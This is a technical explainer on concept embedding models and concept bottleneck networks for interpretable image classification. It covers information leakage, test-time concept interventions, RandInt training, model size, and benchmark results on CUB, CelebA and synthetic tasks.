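# Concept embedding models: representing each concept with learned vectors

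## Scalar concept bottlenecks and the problem of missing concepts (2020–2021)

A concept embedding model is a neural network that predicts human-named concepts, such as "has white wings", and represents each one with learned vectors, which it uses to predict the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Concept Embedding Models* as a successor to the concept bottleneck model, which usually represents each concept with a single number. A concept bottleneck model works well when its named concepts contain all the information the task needs. Often they don't, and either the model loses accuracy or its numbers no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

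An ordinary image classifier maps pixels directly to a label, and its internal values have no agreed meaning. A radiologist who notices a bone spur that the network has missed therefore has no way to enter that fact. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that accept such corrections. The idea of predicting attributes and then the label was about a decade old, from work on recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end networks had overtaken those systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues gave a simple way to turn a modern network into a concept bottleneck model, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a term to the training loss that trains each unit to match its concept.

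### From pixels to concepts to species

The model consists of a concept encoder, g, which turns an input image x into k values, one for each named concept, and a label predictor, f, which turns those values into a task label. The whole prediction is therefore f(g(x)). The image affects the predicted label only through the k concept values, hence the name "bottleneck". Training requires examples with both a task label and concept labels, but at test time the model needs only the image.

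Much of the research on these models uses CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers, not birders, labelled the photographs for 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their labels are noisy, since workers can disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. These fall into 28 groups of mutually exclusive attributes, such as wing colours or sizes. The vote removes real differences between males and females or young and old birds. It also gives each species its own fixed profile of 112 answers, so the true concepts are enough to identify the species.

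Given a photograph of a raven, the encoder, here a large pretrained image network, reduces the pixels to 112 scores called logits, each of which can be any real number. Suppose the logits are 3.5 for "black wings", 1.1 for "medium size" and −1.4 for "large size" (invented numbers). The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts these to probabilities of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.20. A Boolean representation rounds each probability to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A scalar bottleneck can pass the logits, the probabilities or the Boolean values to the label predictor.

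On CUB, the label predictor is a single linear layer. It computes a weighted sum of the 112 concept values for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. Ravens and crows are both black birds with black beaks, and size helps distinguish them. If a raven's value for "medium" is high and its value for "large" is low, the model wrongly predicts crow.

### Three ways to train the two parts

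Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's own predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum:

task loss + λ × concept loss

The weight λ determines how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors. As λ falls to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network without concepts, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

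Koh and colleagues compared the three on CUB and on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The X-rays are labeled with ten clinical concepts, such as joint space narrowing, and the models predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The table gives the share of birds each model misclassified and the root mean square error of its X-ray grades.

| Training | The label predictor learns from | CUB error | OAI error |
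|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | predictions of a frozen encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced performance on the bird images but not on the X-rays. Joint training recovered most of the loss because it can adjust the concept values to suit the task, a flexibility that researchers soon criticized.

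### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of the design is the concept intervention, in which a person sets a concept to its true value at test time and the model recomputes its label. A person could intervene on the misclassified raven's concepts in this way.

1. The user reads the predicted concepts and finds "medium size" at 0.75 for a bird that is plainly large.
2. She corrects the whole size group in one go: "large" becomes 1, and "medium" and the other sizes become 0.
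3. All other concepts keep their predicted values.
4. The label predictor computes the 200 totals again from the edited list, and raven now scores above crow.

This requires no retraining. If the label predictor takes logits instead of probabilities, step 2 needs a workaround, because no fixed logit value means "yes". Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They also trained a joint model that passes probabilities. Without corrections, it made more errors than the logit version (22.4% against 19.9%), but it responded better to corrections.

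Plotting task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts gives an intervention curve. On the X-rays, two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but best once all ten concepts had their true values, because their label predictors had trained on true concepts. In one joint model with a very low λ, corrections slightly increased the error, so good task accuracy does not guarantee that corrections will help. All these curves somewhat overstate the benefit of corrections, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the bird data, because the simulated expert takes the answers from the dataset and never makes a mistake.

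### When the concepts leave something out

A concept set is incomplete when it does not contain all the information needed to predict the task label. Someone who wants to recognise reptiles and has labels for fur and stripes but none for scales is in this position. The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. I(Y; X | C) is the amount by which the input X still reduces uncertainty about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. A set is incomplete if

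I(Y; X | C) > 0,

that is, if the image contains something useful for the task that the concepts miss.

CUB's concept set is complete by construction because each species has a fixed concept profile. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that most real datasets have incomplete concept sets. Labelling many concepts for every example is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need.

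Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a controlled task from CelebA, a large collection of face photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each. They took the eight attributes whose answers are closest to an even split and read the answers as a binary number, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes. For example, a face with the answers 10110100 belongs to class 180. The model gets concept labels for the first six attributes but not the last two. To save computing time, the researchers kept every twelfth image, about 16,900 in total, and shrank each to 64 by 64 pixels.

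Six yes/no concept labels have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a label predictor that receives only the true labels can separate at most 64 groups of faces, each containing four classes. For example, the labels 101101 fit classes 180, 181, 182 and 183 equally well. If all four combinations of the two missing attributes are equally common within every group, the predictor can do no better than guess one of the four classes, which is right 25% of the time. The missing information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so I(Y; X | C) is 2 bits if the photograph shows both attributes clearly.

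The assumption is only an approximation. Each balanced attribute splits the data almost evenly on its own, but facial attributes tend to be correlated, and the ceiling rises above 25% wherever one of the four combinations is more common than the others. Still, even if a person corrects all six concepts, a predictor that works from clean yes/no values can't tell the four classes apart.

### Soft values that carry more than their names

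Some scalar bottlenecks exceed such a ceiling. The exact value of a probability such as 0.62 can depend on anything in the image, not only on how likely the concept is to be present. Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true label contains.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracles had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not far from the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. A unit named after one clinical sign could only allow such accurate predictions by carrying information about the grade itself. The errors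 of sequential and independent models were much closer to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only regime that provides the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

Separate training did not fully solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to decide whether handwritten digits are odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. Their true labels were therefore useless for the task, and accuracy should have been 50%, but the model reached 69%. Its encoder had never trained on odd and even, so the task could not have caused it to encode the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how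 far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance is related to which other digit the image resembles, so the label predictor can use it to help tell odd from even.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a missing concept directly. In a toy dataset, three independent quantities are each positive half of the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model has labelled concepts for only the first two. When those two agree, which happens half of the time, they determine the label. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on the third, so a model given only the two true concepts has to guess, and its best possible accuracy overall is 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues put this limit at about 83%, but the direct count gives 75%, which is also what their own network reached from the true concept labels. Jointly trained bottlenecks with the same two concepts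 passed 90% when the concept loss had a low weight, because the two units had also encoded part of the third quantity.

Leakage helps accuracy, but it means the concept values no longer support the explanations people build on them. If a predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a strong predictor of Parkinson's disease, a doctor would like to infer that tremors and the disease occur together in the data. With leakage that inference fails, because the probability may be predictive due to other information it encodes. In the toy task, the learned label predictor also gave the first concept more importance than it really has. Leakage also affects corrections. When a person correctly replaces a concept value of 0.62 with 1, any other information encoded in the 0.62 is lost, and if the concept set is incomplete, the label predictor may have been relying on it.

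An obvious solution is to round the concept values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that models with soft values scored well on test tasks designed to have uninformative concepts, and that rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with such concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that bottlenecks with rounded values, called hard bottlenecks, have no leakage by definition, provided that the encoder learns independently of the task.

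Mahinpei and colleagues were more cautious. They drew random planes through the space of digit images and treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a model predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy from yes/no values and 92% from soft values. The 78% is not leakage in the sense used here, since the yes/no labels themselves contain the information, but it shows that a concept can help with a task without being meaningful. Rounding also does nothing for missing concepts, and on the CelebA task it brings back the limit on accuracy that they impose.

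### Extra units without names

The other early response was the hybrid bottleneck, which keeps one unit for each labelled concept and adds unlabelled units that can carry any information useful for the task. Researchers hoped the extra units would represent the missing concepts, so that each labelled unit would represent only its own concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their toy task with one extra unit and judged that it failed. They measured what each unit contained with the AUC, the probability that a unit gives a higher value to a random positive case than to a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Over repeated runs, the extra unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it also held information about the two labelled concepts. The AUC result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because an AUC near 0 means that a unit ranks the cases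 almost perfectly in reverse, and nothing in the training fixes the direction of an unlabelled unit. This average and spread are roughly what one would expect if the unit had captured the missing concept in many runs, sometimes in reverse.

Without the extra unit, the labelled units predicted the missing concept with AUCs of about 0.75. Adding it lowered the AUCs to 0.68 and 0.69, close to the 0.64 and 0.66 in a model that had labels for all three concepts. The extra unit seems to have reduced the information about the missing concept in the labelled units, but they still carried some.

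A more lasting objection to hybrid bottlenecks is that correcting a concept may not change the label. Koh and colleagues had already considered adding a side channel from the input to the label to compensate for incomplete concept sets, but noted that a person cannot cleanly correct a concept if the side channel also uses it implicitly. The unnamed units in a hybrid bottleneck create the same problem. Suppose they contain enough information to suggest "crow" on their own, and a user changes the size from medium to large. The unnamed units stay the same, so if the label predictor has learned to give the named size unit little weight, the label stays the same too.

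Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues objected to hybrid models mainly because their added capacity belongs to no particular concept. They instead attached the capacity to the concepts themselves, giving each one a vector for its presence and another for its absence, so that correcting a concept switches between the two.

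## How a concept embedding model works (2022)

A concept embedding model (CEM) still consists of a concept encoder g and a label predictor f, and still makes its prediction as f(g(x)), but its encoder produces a learned vector, called an embedding, for each concept. The encoder, designed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, computes two vectors per concept from the image, uses them to estimate how likely the concept is to be present, and mixes them in proportion to that estimate.

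A single vector per concept could also hold information that the concept labels miss, but it would be hard for a person to correct. Someone who sees that a bird has white wings can't say which sixteen numbers should represent that fact. With one vector for "present" and another for "absent", they only have to say which applies.

### Two vectors for each concept

The first component is a large image network, ψ, which turns the image x into a list of numbers called the latent code, h = ψ(x). For the bird and face photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used ResNet-34, a pretrained network with 34 layers, and changed the size of its last layer. All the concepts share the whole latent code.

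Each concept then has two small layers of its own, which both take h as input:

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺)

c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻)

The active embedding c⁺ represents the concept being present, and the inactive embedding c⁻ represents it being absent. Each is a vector with m entries, where m is 16 in the experiments on photographs. W⁺ and W⁻ are tables of learned weights, and b⁺ and b⁻ are learned constants, so each entry starts as a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. The function a, called a leaky ReLU, then leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size.

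The model has 224 of these layers for the 112 concepts in the bird dataset CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that deeper networks could replace them, but they chose single layers to limit how fast the model grows with the number of concepts.

The model computes both vectors for every image, whether or not the concept is present, so a photograph of a crow produces an active embedding for "has white wings" as well as an inactive one. Both vectors depend on h, so two photographs of white-winged birds will generally produce different active embeddings. Most of the differences between a CEM and a scalar bottleneck follow from this.

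### From two vectors to a probability

The model next estimates the concept probability, p. It joins the two embeddings end to end into a list of 2m numbers and applies a scoring function:

p = σ(w · [c⁺, c⁻] + b)

Here w holds one learned weight for each of the 2m numbers, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. When m is 16, the scoring function has 32 weights and one constant, and all concepts share these 33 parameters. The layers for "has white wings" and the layers for "has a hooked beak" must therefore learn to express presence in the same way.

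The model estimates p from the embeddings, whereas a scalar bottleneck in effect estimates it directly from h. An error in p therefore changes the embeddings during training. If the model gives "has white wings" a probability of 0.1 for a white-winged bird, the concept loss adjusts both c⁺ and c⁻, as well as the layers that produce them.

The concept label still constrains the embeddings only loosely. The scoring function reduces the 32 numbers in a pair of vectors to one weighted sum, so the label constrains one direction in a 32-dimensional space, and the vectors can vary in the other 31 without changing p. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the whole embedding as supervised, which is right in the sense that any entry can affect the concept probability. But the embedding also has plenty of room for information unrelated to the concept, and a CEM can use that room to represent whatever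 the labelled concepts leave out.

### Mixing, joining and predicting the label

The concept's final representation is a weighted average of its two embeddings:

v = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The vector v is almost the same as the active embedding when p is close to 1, almost the same as the inactive one when p is close to 0, and halfway between them when p is 0.5.

The model concatenates the mixed vectors of all k concepts into a bottleneck of k × m numbers. On CUB that is 112 × 16 = 1,792, compared with 112 in a scalar bottleneck. The CelebA face task has six labelled concepts, so its bottleneck grows from 6 numbers to 96.

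The label predictor is usually a single linear layer, as in the bird models of Koh and colleagues, but it has sixteen weights per concept for each species, where a scalar bottleneck has one. A scalar bottleneck usually represents an absent concept as 0, which adds nothing to any species' total, whereas a CEM uses the concept's inactive embedding, which can contain evidence, for example that the wings are brown.

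As in a scalar bottleneck, the explanation a user sees for a CEM's prediction is the list of concept probabilities, not these vectors. The label predictor doesn't receive the probabilities directly. They affect the label only by setting the proportions of each mixture.

### The training loss

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train all the parts together by minimising the average over the training data of

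task loss + α × concept loss

Both losses are cross-entropies, meaning each is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For a concept with probability p, the loss is −ln(p) if the concept is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 if the concept is present and 0.11 if it is absent.

The weight α has the same role as λ in the joint training of scalar bottlenecks. If α were 0, the concept labels would not affect training, and p would be a mixing proportion with no agreed meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set α to 5 on CUB and to 1 on CelebA and their synthetic tasks. On the two photograph datasets, they also weighted the concept loss to compensate for concepts that are much more often absent than present, or the reverse.

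The right value of α depends on the task. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) say in *Learning to Receive Help* that the concept-loss weight needs tuning in every jointly trained bottleneck, with or without embeddings. Users of the public code released by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have a particular reason to check α, because its default is 0.01, which is 1/500 of the value in the CUB experiments.

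A larger α favours accurate concept probabilities, but the loss has no term that penalises other information in the embeddings. In a scalar bottleneck, one number has to match the concept label and carry anything else the task needs, so a large α limits how much extra information it can carry. A CEM can reduce the concept loss and the task loss at once by using different directions of its vectors for each.

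A CEM has no exact equivalent of independent training because a dataset can provide true labels for concepts such as "has white wings", but not true embeddings. The label predictor therefore has to learn from vectors that the encoder produces.

### A correction, worked through

Suppose a model has one concept, "has white wings", with an active and an inactive embedding of two numbers each (all the numbers here are invented). For a photograph of a white-winged bird in shadow, the active embedding is (2, 0) and the inactive embedding is (0, 1). The scoring weights are 0.4 and 0 for the active embedding and 0.5 and −3 for the inactive one, with a constant of zero. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.1, so the model wrongly judges that the wings are not white.

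The mixture is

0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9).

If the label weights for the species are (1, −1), its score is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

When a person corrects the concept to "present", the model replaces p with 1, so the mixture becomes the active embedding, (2, 0), and the score rises to 2. On CUB, a person corrects a whole group of attributes together, so correcting the wing colour to "white" changes "white" to its active embedding and every other wing colour to its inactive one. Unlike corrections in a scalar bottleneck that uses logits, this procedure needs no percentile values, because "certainly present" and "certainly absent" are the two ends of the mixture.

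A second photograph shows a white-winged bird of another species. Its inactive embedding is the same, but its active embedding is (2, 1.5). The second entry might reflect bill shape, for which this model has no concept label. That entry has a scoring weight of 0, so the concept probability is again 0.1. After the same correction, the score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

A scalar bottleneck that multiplies the concept probability by 3 and subtracts 1 gives the same scores as the CEM on the first photograph.

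| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Active embedding | (2, 0) | (2, 1.5) |
| Inactive embedding | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Concept probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 1.05) |
| CEM score before correction | −0.7 | −0.85 |
| CEM score after correction | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scalar score before correction | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Scalar score after correction | 2 | 2 |

The scalar bottleneck gives the two corrected photographs the same score because each corrected concept is the same number in both. A CEM can distinguish images with identical concept labels even after a person corrects every concept.

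In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expressed this difference by writing a single intervention rule for both kinds of model, in which a correction sets the mixing proportion to 1 or 0. A scalar bottleneck is the special case where the active embedding is always the number 1 and the inactive embedding is always 0, whereas in a CEM both embeddings depend on the image.

On the CelebA task, this removes the limit that the six concept labels impose. After all six corrections, a CEM's six vectors can still differ from face to face, so it can separate the four classes that share each set of labels if the vectors have learned to distinguish them. A hybrid bottleneck can also separate these classes, but it uses unnamed units that corrections don't change, whereas a CEM keeps the extra information in the vectors that the corrections select. This information counts as leakage because it goes beyond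 the concepts' true labels, so a CEM depends on leakage by design.

The example also shows that the same correction can have effects of different sizes. With a linear label predictor, correcting a concept to "present" changes a class score by

(1 − p) × (score of c⁺ − score of c⁻).

The change is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the first photograph and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for the second. In the scalar bottleneck, the change is 2.7 for both photographs and for any other image with a concept probability of 0.1.

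The formula doesn't guarantee that setting a concept to its true value helps. Suppose the active embedding for some image of the right species were (0, 2), with the same inactive embedding. The concept probability would be about 0.05, and correcting the concept would lower the species' score from about −1.05 to −2. For a correction to help, the active embedding has to be useful on the images where the model predicted that the concept was absent, and ordinary joint training does little to ensure this.

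### RandInt: corrections during training

The reason is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each value in the network changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust these values. If G is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixed vector v, then by the chain rule the active embedding directly receives p × G and the inactive embedding directly receives (1 − p) × G.

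For the white-winged bird in shadow, p is 0.1, so nine-tenths of this direct signal goes to the inactive embedding, and the model learns to recognise the species mainly from the vector for "wings not white". A correction at test time would then switch to the active embedding, which the task loss has hardly trained on images like this one. The task loss also changes p itself if a different mixture makes the label easier to predict.

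Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addressed this with RandInt (short for random interventions), which corrects randomly chosen concepts during training. Let t be the concept's true value, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The mixed vector is then

v = t·c⁺ + (1 − t)·c⁻, with probability p_int

v = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, with probability 1 − p_int

The model makes this draw separately for every concept. At test time it always uses the predicted probability, unless a person corrects the concept.

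When RandInt sets a concept to its true value, the task loss trains only the embedding for that value. The table shows how the direct signal divides for the bird in shadow.

| Training step | Share to active embedding | Share to inactive embedding | Does the task loss also adjust p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, p = 0.1 | 10% | 90% | yes |
| RandInt step, concept present | 100% | 0% | no |
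| RandInt step, concept absent | 0% | 100% | no |

The concept loss still trains both embeddings in all three cases, because the model still computes p and compares it with the label. RandInt has the most effect when p is wrong or uncertain. If the model gives a present concept a probability of 0.99, setting it to 1 barely changes the mixture.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, which randomly switches off a network's units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. With k concepts there are 2ᵏ possible sets of corrected concepts, and training with RandInt in effect averages over models that each have a different set corrected.

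The default value of p_int, 0.25, comes from an experiment on CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs with different values and measured their validation accuracy, both without corrections and as more concept groups were corrected. Higher values slightly reduced accuracy without corrections and made corrections considerably more effective, but this gain levelled off at around 0.25. They report that 0.25 also worked well on their other datasets. However, CUB is a somewhat easy dataset for choosing p_int because its concept set is complete, and the experiment doesn't show whether an incomplete set would favour a different value. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), which studies training with wrong concept labels, also reports that random interventions on 25% of the concepts helped its CEMs.

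With an intervention probability of 0.25, RandInt sets an average of 28 of the 112 concepts to their true values in each training step on a bird photograph, and one and a half of the six on the face task. It corrects all six only once in 4,096 draws on average, or for about three faces in each pass through the training images, so the label predictor rarely trains with every concept corrected. On CUB, RandInt corrects concepts individually, whereas a person at test time corrects whole groups. The intervention-aware models of 2023 replaced these purely random draws with a learned choice of concepts.

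### Why RandInt can harm scalar bottlenecks

RandInt works on any bottleneck that passes probabilities to its label predictor, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected that in scalar models with incomplete concept sets, it would reduce rather than increase the effect of test-time concept corrections on the label. In these models, a concept's soft value can leak information about the missing concepts, and RandInt removes that information by replacing the value with exactly 1 or 0. As with dropout, the label predictor may then learn to depend less on that concept.

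The fixed value also stops the task gradient. Since 1 is a constant, the encoder learns nothing from the task loss through that concept at that step. In a CEM, the chosen embedding is still computed from the image, so the task loss can continue to improve it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected a complete concept set to reverse the result for scalar models. As p_int approaches 1, the label predictor trains only on true concepts, which is close to independent training, and Koh and colleagues had found that independently trained models responded well to corrections. To check both predictions, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained all their comparison models with p_int at 0.25. RandInt reduced the performance of scalar bottlenecks on CelebA and slightly improved it on CUB. These results agree with the explanation, but two datasets can't establish a general rule, especially when they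 differ in much more than completeness.

### Size and computing cost

A CEM's bottleneck is sixteen times wider than a scalar one, but the whole model grows far less because most of its parameters are in the image network. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 21,364,728 parameters for a model with a scalar bottleneck and 25,743,889 for a CEM, an increase of 20%. Counting the parameters in the layers used on CUB gives exactly these totals if the latent code h has 1,000 entries.

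| Part of the model | Scalar bottleneck | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, including its last layer | 21,342,128 | 21,797,672 |
| Layers for active and inactive embeddings | none | 3,587,584 |
| Shared scoring function | none | 33 |
| Label predictor | 22,600 | 358,600 |
| Total | 21,364,728 | 25,743,889 |

This conflicts with the 2022 description, in which h has 16 entries, the same size as one embedding. A CEM built that way would have about 21.7 million parameters, less than 2% more than the scalar bottleneck. The smaller latent code would also limit how much separate information the embeddings could hold, because all 224 embeddings of a bird photograph would be functions of the same 16 numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also reported 25.7 million parameters for CEMs on CUB in 2023, so the later experiments seem to have used the larger latent code.

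Estimates of the extra training time vary. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured an increase of less than 10% per epoch (one pass through the training data) on CUB and CelebA, and found no significant difference in the number of training epochs. RandInt adds almost no training time, because it only multiplies the probabilities by a random mask of ones and zeros and fills in the true values.

The 2023 measurements on CUB are similar. An epoch took 40.8 seconds for a CEM and 37.8 seconds for a jointly trained scalar bottleneck that passes probabilities, a difference of 8%. The CEMs needed 174 epochs on average and the scalar models 226, so the CEMs finished sooner, although both epoch counts varied widely between runs. The gap was larger in the 2025 work on wrong concept labels, at 1.40 minutes per epoch against 1.13, or 24%. The paper says that CEMs roughly double the training time, but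 its figures support that only for a different, probabilistic model. All these times depend on the hardware and implementation, but none suggests that the extra computation is a serious obstacle to using a CEM.

A later implementation, PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.predictors.mix*, extends the mixture to concepts with more than two values. For example, a colour concept with four possible values has four embeddings and four probabilities, so the model no longer has to treat each colour as a separate yes/no concept. The code can also add the mixed vectors together instead of joining them, which keeps the bottleneck at m numbers however many concepts there are.

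For a yes/no concept, this library starts with one embedding and splits it into two inside the label predictor. The splitting layer is not used to predict the concept, so only the task loss trains it. In the 2022 design, by contrast, the concept loss trains the layers that produce both embeddings. Two models called "concept embedding models" can therefore differ in how closely their active and inactive embeddings are tied to the concept labels.

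### How long the embeddings need to be

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested different values of m on CelebA and on a version of CUB with only 28 of its 112 concepts. They reduced the number of concepts so that short embeddings would make the bottleneck narrow. With m = 2, the model has to distinguish 200 species using 56 numbers. For every value of m, they also trained a hybrid bottleneck model and an ordinary network without concepts, both with the same total bottleneck width as the CEM.

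CEMs needed about 8 to 16 entries per embedding to match or beat the ordinary networks and the hybrids. Above that size their accuracy changed little, and corrections had much the same effect at all moderate sizes. Performance became sensitive to the size only at four entries or fewer. Even with two entries (m = 2) on the reduced CUB, the CEM trailed the ordinary network by less than 1.5 percentage points in accuracy.

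Comparing CEMs with hybrids of equal width is also a fairer test of the design than comparing them only with a scalar bottleneck. A CEM has many more numbers in its bottleneck than a scalar model, so some of its advantage could come from the extra width. The CEMs still tended to outperform the equally wide hybrids, except when the embeddings were very short. This suggests that attaching the extra capacity to the named concepts does not reduce accuracy and may increase it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used embeddings with 128 entries for the synthetic tasks, which have only two or three concepts each. They chose 16 for the photographs because those datasets have more concepts, and 16 is also the default in their released code.

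## What the first experiments showed about accuracy and interventions (2022)

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested CEMs on two photograph datasets and three synthetic tasks. CEMs had the highest accuracy on both photograph datasets and came within half a percentage point of the best model on every synthetic task. The scalar bottlenecks did much worse on some tasks, but only partly because of missing concepts.

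### Five tasks and five models

The photograph tasks are CUB, which has a complete set of 112 concepts, and the CelebA face task, which has an incomplete set of six. Each synthetic task has 3,000 examples, and each example's input is a few numbers.

In the XOR task, the model receives two numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number is greater than 0.5, and the label is "yes" if exactly one concept is true.

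The Trigonometry task starts from three hidden random numbers centred on zero, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The model receives seven numbers that depend on them, such as sin(h₁) + h₁. Each of the three concepts is whether one of the hidden numbers is positive, and the label is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is positive.

The Dot task has two hidden arrows in the plane, v₁ and v₂, with random directions and lengths. The model receives four numbers, the coordinates of the arrows' sum and difference. The first concept is true if v₁ points within 90 degrees of the direction (1, 1), and the second is true if v₂ points within 90 degrees of (−1, −1). The label is "yes" if the two arrows point within 90 degrees of each other, meaning their dot product is positive.

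Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Trigonometry to show the advantage of soft values over yes/no values, and Dot to show the advantage of embeddings over soft values. Large gaps on these tasks therefore show that yes/no and soft values can fail, but not that they often do.

The researchers compared the CEM with two scalar bottlenecks, a hybrid bottleneck and an ordinary network without concept labels. The Boolean scalar model passes yes/no values to its label predictor, and the "fuzzy" one passes sigmoid probabilities. All five models had encoders of the same capacity and a linear label predictor. The hybrid and the ordinary network had bottlenecks as wide as the CEM's, while the scalar models kept one number per concept. The researchers trained every model with five random seeds. They repeated the comparison on the photographs with a smaller image network, which lowered all the accuracies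 but did not change the ranking.

The table gives the mean task accuracy on test data, in per cent.

| Task | Do the true concepts determine the label? | No concepts | Boolean | Sigmoid | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | yes | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | no | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | no | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | yes | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
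| CelebA | no | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Some of the published 95% confidence intervals can't be right. For example, the hybrid's accuracy of 99.23% on XOR has an interval of zero width, which implies that all five runs had exactly that accuracy. But no run can score 99.23% on the 600-example test set, because 595 correct answers give 99.17% and 596 give 99.33%. Differences of a few tenths of a point on the synthetic tasks are best treated as ties.

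### Why the scalar models fell behind

On XOR, the scalar models did no better than chance, even though the concepts contain everything the task needs. The cause is the linear label predictor, which computes a score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b from the two concept values and answers "yes" if the score is positive. To solve the task, it needs positive scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But each pair of scores adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative.

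A linear predictor could still get three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%. Training doesn't produce such a predictor, because when the combinations are equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when both weights are zero and every example gets a probability of one half.

The CEM also has a linear predictor, but its encoder receives both input numbers. The embedding for the first concept can therefore contain information about the second, so the encoder can do the part of the task that the predictor can't. A scalar bottleneck with one hidden layer in its label predictor could also solve XOR from the two concepts alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only linear predictors in these experiments, so the 48-point gap on XOR is not evidence that a task with complete concepts needs embeddings.

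The concept set for Trigonometry is incomplete. The signs of h₁ and h₂ determine the label only when they agree; otherwise the label depends on which quantity is larger in magnitude. As in the toy task of Mahinpei and colleagues, this limits the accuracy from the true concepts to 75%, and the Boolean model's 77.8% is close to that limit for a test set of 600. The sigmoid model matched the CEM at 98.4% with a single number per concept, because that number is a probability and can leak a quantity's size as well as its sign.

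Soft values didn't help on Dot, where the sigmoid model reached 48.2% and the CEM 97.1%. Both explanations apply to this gap. Each arrow has one component along the diagonal (1, 1) and one across it, and the dot product v₁ · v₂ is the product of the two components along the diagonal plus the product of the two across it. The concepts determine the sign of the first product but contain no information about the second. The two products have the same sign half of the time, and their total then has that sign too. When their signs differ, the first product is larger in magnitude half of the time and so sets the sign of the total. The concepts are therefore enough to predict the label with 75% accuracy.

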